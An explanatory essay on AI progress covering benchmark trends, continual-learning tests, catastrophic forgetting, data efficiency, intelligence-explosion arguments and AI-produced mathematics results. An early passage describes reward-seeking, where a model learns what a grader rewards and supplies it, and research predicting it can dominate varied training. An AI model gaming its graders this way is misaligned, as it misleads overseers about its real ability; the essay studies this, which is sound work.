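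A developer could separate the two explanations by leaving one field out of a model's later training while improving it at everything else. If the model's score in the missing field kept pace with the index, the shared factor would reflect general ability. If that score stalled, the index would mostly be measuring how much the training covered. Outsiders can run a weaker check by writing tests in fields that no developer has a reason to target and comparing models released at about the same time. The private Witness games came close to such a test for Claude Opus 5, and the results pointed towards practice as the explanation. The small-model experiments suggest a mixture, with real transfer between some fields and very little between others.

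Van der Weij and colleagues predict in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Suppose a model makes 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly between environments. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. With 1,000 environments, it has ten. A strategy that works everywhere has 10,000 chances in both cases.

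The winning strategy could be a good habit, such as checking one's work, or it could be reward-seeking, where a model works out what the grader rewards and supplies it. *Physics of RL* made a similar prediction earlier, using a simplified mathematical model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it is very rare at the start. This suggests another reason for benchmark scores to rise together, since a model that is good at guessing how tests award marks would do better on all of them. That skill would help less in a job where nobody has decided what counts as success.

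### Where an agent can keep a lesson

An agent whose weights stay fixed has to store what it learns outside them. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so part of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

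The agent could keep what it learns about prices in several places:

| Place | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | Every query and result, word for word | Everything, once the session ends or the context fills up |
| Written notes | "Electronics prices are in cents" | Whatever the agent didn't think to write down |
| Automatic summary | The general course of the work | Exact details, such as column names |
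| Weights | Habits and skills that are hard to put into words | Possibly some older skills |

Another weakness of full context is that outdated facts stay in it next to their replacements. A person can easily read and correct notes. A change to the weights takes up no room in the context but is much harder to inspect or undo.

### Do agents get better with experience?

A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the later problems may be easier. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice on the same problems, once with its earlier experience and once from a fresh start each time. They report the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered:

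$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{fresh score}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{fresh score}}$$

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full context, gained 25.4% using the simplest method. The same model gained 18.2% when it had to rely on its own notes. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full context and 7.8% with notes. However, it gained 20.2% with software that stores facts and retrieves the relevant ones, so special memory systems aren't always worse.

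When the task changed, though, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes carried over the most useful knowledge to the new version, while systems with the full context picked up new information faster. A common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback. In three of the six kinds of work, including poker, even the best system gained almost nothing from experience. Systems with the full context may also have done well partly because each sequence had only tens of problems, whereas a year of someone's work would not fit in the context.

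Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, ran a similar comparison with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Five agents worked through sequences of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes per problem. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents that remembered earlier problems were ahead by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. On average, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly worse when they remembered earlier problems.

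Some of the early lead comes from reaching a working solution sooner, since an agent scores zero until it has one. With experience, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got there about nine minutes earlier. This is useful to anyone who pays for computing time, but we would usually expect a person who had done related projects for months to work better as well as faster. Half an hour may also be long enough for an agent without experience to rediscover most of what it needs. Except for GPT-5.6 Sol, each comparison rests on a single pair of runs.

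*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is the test that looks most like a job. Professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old processor design. The agent has to list the fixes the team has missed, investigate a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, get them through a security review, and then write to customers about the bugs in chips they already own. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of assignments when it could revise each one once after feedback. It completed all five assignments in 23.3% of tasks.

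These scores understate how well the agents did, because an assignment passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, with about 27 items on average, and a failure at any stage also counts as a failure at every later stage. Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments and between 66% and 85% of the later ones it reached. More importantly, nobody ran the agents from a fresh start for comparison, so the test can't show whether they learned poorly or the assignments were just hard. The harness did make a big difference. The same six models passed 28% of assignments with a harness called Hermes-Agent and 17% with one called OpenClaw, though the two differ in more than memory.

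### How new training erases old skills

All three tests kept the weights fixed. Updating them after every task can improve one skill but damage another, because a neural network stores many skills in the same weights. Researchers demonstrated this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

In a recent example from Yang and colleagues, a 4-billion-weight model scored 38.3% on science after it was trained on science. They then trained it on maths, and its science score fell to 25.4%, about what guessing would achieve. Part of the drop may have come from losing the habit of answering multiple-choice questions, which the maths problems did not require. When they trained the model on maths first and then science, it scored 40.8% on science.

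Models do not always forget what they learned earlier when they practise something new. The same model lost only 0.8 points when it practised logic or puzzles after science. It also did well when it practised a mix of the fields, scoring 80% on maths, 40% on science and 95% on logic. But the order of practice can hinder later learning. The model reached only 64% on logic after practising science, then maths, then logic, compared with 88% after practising logic alone.

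One standard remedy is to mix old problems in with the new ones. Others restrict how much the weights most important to old skills can change, or freeze the original weights and train a small additional set. These methods are harder to use for an assistant that learns something every day. Its developer would have to keep checking thousands of old skills, and would need separate weights for each customer to ensure that one company's secrets didn't reach another. Developers have understandably preferred notes and longer contexts.

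### How much language does a child need?

People seem to learn from far less data than AI models do. Suppose a child hears 15,000 words a day. That comes to about 55 million words by the age of ten. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a token is three-quarters of a word on average, the ratio is

$$\frac{36 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{15{,}000 \times 365 \times 10} \approx 490{,}000$$

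The model was trained on almost half a million times as many words as the child heard. The exact figures hardly matter, because even if the child had heard twice as many words, the ratio would still be almost a quarter of a million to one.

One objection is that children also learn from what they see, but vision can't account for the whole gap in language, because children who are blind from birth still learn to talk fluently. LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with the eyes sending the brain around 2 million bytes per second. That makes about 115 trillion bytes, close to the size of Qwen3's training text at four bytes per token. But most of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next.

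Evolution, to which Amodei partly compares pretraining, might explain more of why children need so little data. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in 750 million bytes. That is far too little space for a library but could be enough for a very good method of learning. If evolution did supply such a method, the objection explains children's efficiency without showing that models learn equally well.

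The comparison is also unfair to the model because a ten-year-old can't write software or read dozens of languages. A fairer question is how much text a model needs to learn what a child knows. In the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, models are trained on 100 million words or fewer, and the best entries have learned a good deal of English grammar. These models are often trained on the same text many times, whereas a child can't replay speech. Still, the gap in grammar seems much smaller than half a million to one. The gap may be much larger for common sense, which is harder to test.

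### Does poor learning hold AI back?

Several prominent researchers argued in 2025 that AI systems are poor at applying what they learn elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expected the second student to have the better career, and thought that models were an extreme version of the first.

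Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI was running out of useful things to learn from human data. They argued that future agents would learn mostly from their own long experience. The rewards would come from the world, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer.

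In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel focused on AI models' lack of continual learning. Patel imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away after a mistake, and giving written notes to the next student, who has never played, and thought no notes would be good enough. Employees are valuable largely because they build up context and learn from their mistakes, Patel thought, and a model that forgets each session can't do this, however clever it is.

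Amodei doubts that this is a serious obstacle, arguing that a context of a million tokens can hold what would take a person days or weeks to learn. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or roughly 50 hours of reading. That would cover many company manuals, but an employee who reads and hears 30,000 words a day would take in as much in five weeks. The approach also suits written material better than a skill such as playing the saxophone.

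Some of the 2025 claims look weaker now. GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people who finish it, which is evidence against the claim that leading models always need vast experience to learn something new. Developers have also used reinforcement learning to move some way towards what Silver and Sutton wanted, but models do most of their practice before release, in environments that people have built.

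Patel's complaint has held up better. In the tests by Asawa and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues, experience brought modest gains or mostly saved time, and neither group tested the newest models or any method that updates the weights. Patel nevertheless brought forward his forecast for superintelligence in November 2026, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Models presumably made that progress without updating their weights as they worked, so a system can evidently do a lot without continual learning. Mathematics may be unusually favourable, however, because a mathematician can write down nearly everything that matters about a problem, whereas a new employee has to learn many things that nobody in the office has written down.

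## Why might machines exceed human intelligence, and what might prevent it?

A system that learns on the job as poorly as current agents do might still outdo people in other ways. The prediction that machines will exceed human intelligence combines three claims: that intelligence above the human level is possible, that machines can reach it, and that they would do so quickly. Writers often treat support for one claim as support for another. But showing that such intelligence is possible does little to establish when machines will reach it, and they could still surpass people eventually even if progress is slow.

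### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

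Good predicted that someone would probably build this machine before 2000. Missing that date does little to weaken his argument, but it has other gaps. It starts with a machine that already far surpasses people, so it can't show that such a machine is possible. It also doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to build. If every redesign took 30 years, progress would be too slow to count as an explosion.

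### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill in the missing steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
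2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also assumes that there are no "defeaters", which Chalmers defines as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on research, or an AI+ that has no motivation to create a successor. Lacking the ability doesn't count as a defeater, because that would make the argument trivially true.

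Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy what it does. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour, which sets aside whether the machine would be conscious.

Whether human-level AI leads to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, depends on how people build it. Parents produce human-level intelligence, but they can't refine the process to produce a genius. A perfect simulation of a brain would likewise be only as intelligent as that brain. With programs that learn, however, developers can usually improve the learning method or train for longer. Developers build the leading systems by training them, so it would be odd if improvement stopped exactly at the human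 level, unless something about learning from human data limited it.

The step to AI++ rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If $I_n$ is the intelligence of one generation and $g_n$ is the fraction by which its successor improves on it, then

$$I_{n+1} = (1 + g_n)\, I_n$$

If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises by more than about 21% in total. Every machine in both series designs a better machine than itself, as Good imagined, but only the first series leads to an intelligence explosion.

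Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but finds the thesis plausible. He points out that the gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed the computer and the average person designed nothing important. This is thin evidence, because Turing could also draw on other people's mathematics and engineering, and a single comparison can't show whether the next gain would be larger or smaller.

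These percentages also depend on treating intelligence as a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against ranking AI systems on one scale, because excellence at one task doesn't show broad ability. Chalmers had anticipated this problem and showed that the argument works without a general measure, as long as one ability, such as programming, can be used to improve itself and is linked to other abilities people care about. Practice at programming didn't make small models better at law, so the link may hold for some abilities and not others. Rapid gains in programming could therefore produce a machine that writes extraordinary software but is still mediocre at legal advice.

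### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways to exceed human intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the relevant chapter for a reading group, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at jobs they can divide. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't in practice, even if it is no faster.

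Thinking faster is different from thinking better. A chimpanzee that thought a million times faster than normal still wouldn't prove a theorem. Having more minds doesn't always make up for their lower quality either. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four strong players.

### What computers can do that brains can't

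Bostrom also listed the advantages that a digital mind would have over a biological one, in a passage that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. These are the main hardware differences:

| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one element | About 200 signals a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of internal signals | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second |
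| Furthest apart two parts can be if a signal must go there and back in 10 milliseconds | 60 centimetres | 1,500 kilometres |
| Number of elements | Just under 100 billion neurons, which must fit in a skull | As many as the owner can house and power |

Output is a better guide to a computer's thinking speed than element speed, because a language model needs an enormous number of chip operations to produce each word. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words per second, while a person speaks two or three. The model is therefore roughly 30 times as fast, far less than the ten-million-fold difference in element speed.

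Size is also an uncertain advantage, because a larger brain or machine helps only if its design makes good use of the extra room. A human brain is about three and a half times as large as a chimpanzee's, but a sperm whale's brain is five times as large as a human's.

Memory seems more useful, because people can keep only four or five items in mind at once, whereas a model can have several books in its context.

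Machines' largest advantage may be that they can be copied. A newborn person is helpless and takes about two decades to train, while a copy of a program starts with everything the original has learned. Copies can also share what they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies periodically synchronising their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. Developers already do something similar in reinforcement learning, where they have many copies of a model practise at once and use the results to improve a single set of weights. After release, though, current agents can share notes with each other but not new skills.

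However, copies also share weaknesses. A thousand copies of the Go program KataGo would all have lost to the same ring attack, and Waymo's cars all sent requests for help during the same power cut.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists similar advantages and adds some drawbacks. Digital computers may use more energy than other hardware would need for the same thinking. The paper also reports Neil Lawrence's argument that people develop deep, abstract ideas because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that restriction might never need to develop such ideas.

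These differences are strong evidence that human intelligence isn't the highest possible. A mathematician who thought ten times as fast and never forgot a result would do better mathematics, and physics doesn't rule out such a mind. Chalmers adds that evolution produced human intelligence only recently, so it would be surprising if it had already reached the limit.

Theory gives weaker support for the idea that machines could exceed human intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a hypothetical agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. No computer can run it, and brute-force approximations need rapidly growing computing power for each small gain. AIXI shows that higher scores are possible in theory, but not that anyone can build a machine that reaches them.

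### Matching 20,000 experts with copies of one

Genewein and colleagues propose that a superintelligence should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and should need no more than about a tenth of the time. We can use invented numbers to illustrate how far speed and copying alone would go towards meeting that standard.

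Take 20,000 experts who each work 2,000 hours a year. In ten years they do 200,000 years of work between them. Now suppose that an AI is exactly as good as one of these experts, thinks ten times as fast and never stops. A year has 8,760 hours, so one copy does as much in a year as 43.8 experts. To do all the work in one year, the AI's owner would need

$$\frac{200{,}000}{43.8} \approx 4{,}600 \text{ copies}$$

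None of these copies would ever have an idea that an ordinary expert couldn't have had.

The calculation holds only if the problem consists entirely of thinking. Suppose the experts spent two of their ten years waiting for experiments that no one can speed up, such as growing cells. The 4,600 copies would need about 2.8 years, 0.8 for the thinking and two for the waiting. A million copies would finish the thinking in 32 hours but still need just over two years in total, so the AI could never be more than five times as fast as the experts.

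It also assumes that the copies can divide the work perfectly. If half of their work repeated the other half, the owner could make up for it by running twice as many copies. But more copies won't help with a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Only speed and longer hours would help there, though they would still cut a year of one expert's reasoning to a little over eight days.

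Chalmers would not count this as greater intelligence, because *The Singularity* treats extra speed alone as something separate. But the distinction would hardly matter to a rival laboratory that finished seven years later.

### Does a mind need the right surroundings?

Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

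Chollet sees the brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and children who grow up without human company never catch up. People with exceptionally high IQs rarely have achievements to match. Chollet concludes that improving the brain alone does as little as speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, but it matters little in a world full of patterns.

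Yudkowsky replies that human minds differ much less from each other than possible minds could, since people all have nearly the same brain. Even the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to conclude that no animal could. He also accepts that a mind needs some experience to learn, but sees no reason why it should need a lot. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned without studying any human games and passed the accumulated skill of human players in three days.

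The point about chimpanzees seems right, but AlphaGo Zero supports Chollet more than Yudkowsky allows. Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly and practise over millions of games. No one has a comparable simulation for running a hospital. The lack of good places to practise could therefore slow AI down a great deal in some fields and hardly at all in others. Superhuman AI would still be possible. In the essay, Chollet expects civilisation as a whole to create AI more intelligent than any single person, but doubts that this AI could then build something better than itself on its own.

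That doubt rests partly on the belief that a single system can't outdo what many people have built up over generations. Superhuman results in single fields, including an early one in Go, are direct evidence against this belief.

### Does progress get harder as it goes?

Chollet's other argument is about the speed of progress. He thinks physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the 50 years before, although science as a whole kept growing. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepted that systems can improve themselves, but said improving one part usually turns another part into the bottleneck. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

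Chollet claims that systems that build on their own growth improve only linearly. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy is such a system, and has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck. That is a fair reply, but exponential growth can be far too slow to count as an explosion. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes 23 years to double.

Genewein and colleagues have a better reply, which is that AI researchers could be added much faster than human ones. The number of human chip researchers took about half a century to grow 18-fold. A company with an AI researcher could run 20 times as many copies within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this would speed up only the thinking, because the copies would still have to wait for experiments. The copies would also need a reliable way to tell whether a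 change had made an AI more intelligent, and nobody has a good general test for abilities beyond the human level.

Nobody knows how large these losses would be. Yudkowsky guesses that making AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to building AI, but with more waste and repetition as developers add more agents. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research should eventually be more informative than either guess.

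The most extreme forecasts seem hard to defend. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that the workers are AIs running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

Speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop this at some point. Chip production would probably stop it much sooner, because the AIs would have to design, manufacture and install new chips in about a day and a half for the tenth doubling.

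Rising difficulty is therefore a strong argument against a sudden intelligence explosion, but a very weak one against machines eventually surpassing humans. A superhuman result in one field barely affects this argument, because one success doesn't show whether the next will take more effort.

### Can AI get beyond human ideas?

Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn mostly from ideas that people have already put into words. They may be very good at combining those ideas but unable to form new basic concepts, such as force and gravity once were. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but where the text contains only what people knew before Newton. This model seems very unlikely to be able to reason its way to general relativity.

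No person could have got from Newton's physics to Einstein's alone either. People needed more than two centuries, telescopes, experiments and a great deal of new mathematics to do it. A fairer test would give the model instruments and let thousands of copies work for a long time.

If the barrier is real, it limits quality, but copies of a human-level system could still outwork people. It would also explain why systems trained on human data might level off near human ability. A superhuman result would weaken this objection only if it depended on a concept that people didn't already have. Mathematics is a good place to look for such a result, because mathematicians can check a new idea without waiting for an experiment.

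### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues offered a mathematical proof that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable, meaning that the time required quickly becomes unmanageable as situations grow more complex. If each extra bit of description doubled the time, a situation described in 300 bits would take around 10<sup>90</sup> steps, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

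The proof assumes favourable conditions for the engineers, who may use any learning method and draw as many perfect examples of human behaviour as they have time for. They have to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that acts as a person might slightly more often than chance would. Van Rooij and colleagues show that anyone who could always do this quickly could also quickly decide whether some short program explains a set of data perfectly or none does much better than guessing. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no fast method exists for that second problem.

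Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He argues that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data by allowing behaviour to follow any pattern. One such pattern is a good secret code, which nobody can learn from examples because it is designed to look random. Human behaviour is not like that, and children learn a lot of it by watching. Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for the kinds of patterns that a particular learning system favours.

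Language models already predict what people write far better than chance, so human writing must have a good deal of structure that machines can find. This suggests that the worst case is a poor guide to human data, though it doesn't refute van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, which is about how difficulty grows in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues make the same general point about complexity limits, since approximate solutions often work well on problems that are intractable in the worst case. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly respond that nobody has identified exactly what makes human behaviour learnable.

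This objection concerns what is possible, not just how fast progress is, but it applies only to machines that learn to think like people. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without imitating human players. Superhuman results in single fields don't refute the theorem, but they make it less relevant because they show that a machine can exceed people without resembling them.

### Are minds too complex to model?

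In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the broadest case that AGI is impossible. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that mathematics can't model such systems well enough to reproduce what they do. They conclude that no computer will match human intelligence, because computers can run only mathematical models.

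They use "complex system" to mean a system with many parts that can change into new kinds of parts. Its behaviour depends on its history and surroundings, and it never settles into a pattern that a sample of its past could represent. Conversation is one of their main examples. A single remark can change the purpose of a whole discussion, so past conversations may be a poor guide to the next one.

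Exact prediction is often impossible, but intelligence may not require it. A forecaster can't tell whether it will rain on a particular street in six weeks, because small errors grow too quickly, but a computer can still simulate six weeks of realistic weather. Similarly, a machine can give a sensible answer in a conversation without predicting what the other person will say next. Doubts about whether machines can converse already look much weaker than in 2022, now that language models can discuss almost any subject at length.

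Yudkowsky usually asks why such arguments don't rule out human intelligence too. Managers, for example, can't model the economy accurately, yet they run companies. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that people, unlike computers, don't depend on mathematical models. The disagreement is then about whether a rough model is good enough for intelligent behaviour, and for conversation it seems to be.

Complexity may still limit how far a machine could surpass humans. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI that can't simulate an economy or a living body accurately has to learn from real events, which it can't speed up. Even a very intelligent machine might therefore forecast a recession only slightly better than the best economists.

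Landgrebe and Smith accept that computers can beat people in closed systems with fixed rules, such as chess. More victories like these would not count against their argument, but superhuman results at treating patients, negotiating or running a company would be much harder for them to explain.

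## Where has AI already gone beyond people, and where does it still trail them?

AI first surpassed people in closed systems with fixed rules. A well-known example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). It started with only the rules of a game and played at random. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search through possible continuations improved those estimates. Training then adjusted the network to match the search results, so the next search started from better estimates. After nine hours of training on thousands of chips, AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading program already far stronger than any person, and won 155 and lost 6.

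Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero learned without human games but relied on a perfect simulation of the rules. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network couldn't play Go. A program can also play at a superhuman level and still have blind spots, as the ring attack on KataGo later showed.

In 2026, AI began to solve research problems in mathematics that people had failed to solve for decades. Mathematics has fixed rules too, but nobody knows in advance which ideas a proof will need.

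### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős found a way to get more pairs from the grid and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture.

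Erdős improved on this by changing which distance counts as one unit. Two grid points that are $a$ steps apart in one direction and $b$ in the other are $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ apart. The number 65 equals both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$, so a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at a distance of $\sqrt{65}$, eight for each sum. If we shrink the grid until $\sqrt{65}$ becomes one unit, nearly every point has 16 neighbours one unit away. Each pair contains two points, so $n$ points give almost $8n$ pairs.

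Other numbers do better still. With 1,105, each point has 32 neighbours, but they are further away, so the grid has to be larger before most points have all of them. As a result, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős's method gives about

$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for infinitely many values of $n$, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero.

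The proof starts from the idea of writing each grid point as $a+bi$, where $i$ is the square root of $-1$. In this number system, 5 is $(2+i)(2-i)$ and 13 is $(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Multiplying $2+i$ by $3+2i$ gives $4+7i$. Swapping $3+2i$ for its mirror image, $3-2i$, gives $8-i$, a different point at the same distance from zero. Each extra factor that can be swapped this way creates more points at equal distance from zero. The model replaced this number system with more complicated ones that have more symmetries and so allow many more unit distances. It then used existing theorems to show that the systems it needed exist.

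The proof combined known ideas in a new way. Number theorists knew the tools well but were very surprised to find them connected to distances between points on a plane. The combination still took some imagination, and the number theorist Arul Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". The mathematician Thomas Bloom gives "a moderated yes" on whether the proof taught people something new about the problem.

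Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* describes a November study in the journal PNAS in which GPT-5.5 Pro reproduced the result in eight attempts, so a very long search seems to have been unnecessary. If GPT-5.5 Pro had no access to the published proof, the study is also good evidence that the first success wasn't a fluke.

OpenAI's staff chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős's questions, and a general-purpose model found the proof without human help. Outside mathematicians checked it and wrote a companion paper explaining it. One of them, Will Sawin of Princeton, showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. For a million points, $n^{0.014}$ is only about 1.2. The new arrangements therefore beat the grid only when $n$ is enormous, but that is enough to disprove the conjecture.

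### The cost of multiplying matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, including when they run AI models. The schoolbook method for two $n \times n$ matrices takes roughly $n^3$ arithmetic operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A four-by-four matrix can be treated as a two-by-two matrix of smaller blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again within them takes $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications instead of 64. Repeating this for larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

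Later researchers lowered it further. The product contains $n^2$ numbers, so the exponent can't be below 2, and many expected that someone would eventually get it arbitrarily close to 2. Ignoring constant factors, these exponents give the following numbers of operations for matrices with 10,000 rows:

| Method | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
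| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| Former hope | 2 | 100 million |

OpenAI's October result was a matrix multiplication method whose exponent can get as close as anyone likes to 9/4, or 2.25. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Rafael Pass then published an independent paper. In November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that any method for multiplying $n \times n$ matrices needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted.

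A computer can find a faster method by trying a lot of candidates. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve did this when it found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method uses. But failed attempts can't prove that no faster method exists, because there are infinitely many methods to try.

The November proof works by contradiction. Mathematicians already knew a minimum amount of arithmetic needed to check that none of several lists contains a repeat. The proof shows that a method of multiplying matrices with an exponent below 9/4, or 2.25, could be used to combine these checks and complete them with less arithmetic than that minimum, so no such method can exist. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was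 more surprised that anyone could prove a limit above 2 than by the value 2.25.

An unnamed internal model wrote the paper, which relies on earlier theorems by people. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean version covers only methods that don't use division, while the paper's theorem also covers methods that do. The result won't make computers faster, but it means researchers can stop looking for an exponent of 2.

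### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians have a formula for estimating how many primes are below a given number. For a trillion, it gives 37,607,950,281, which is about 38,000 more than the true count of 37,607,912,018. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is a million.

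Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose input is a complex number. The function equals zero at infinitely many points. Some are easy to locate, and the hypothesis is that all the others lie on a single vertical line. If any of those others were off the line, the primes would sometimes deviate further from the formula.

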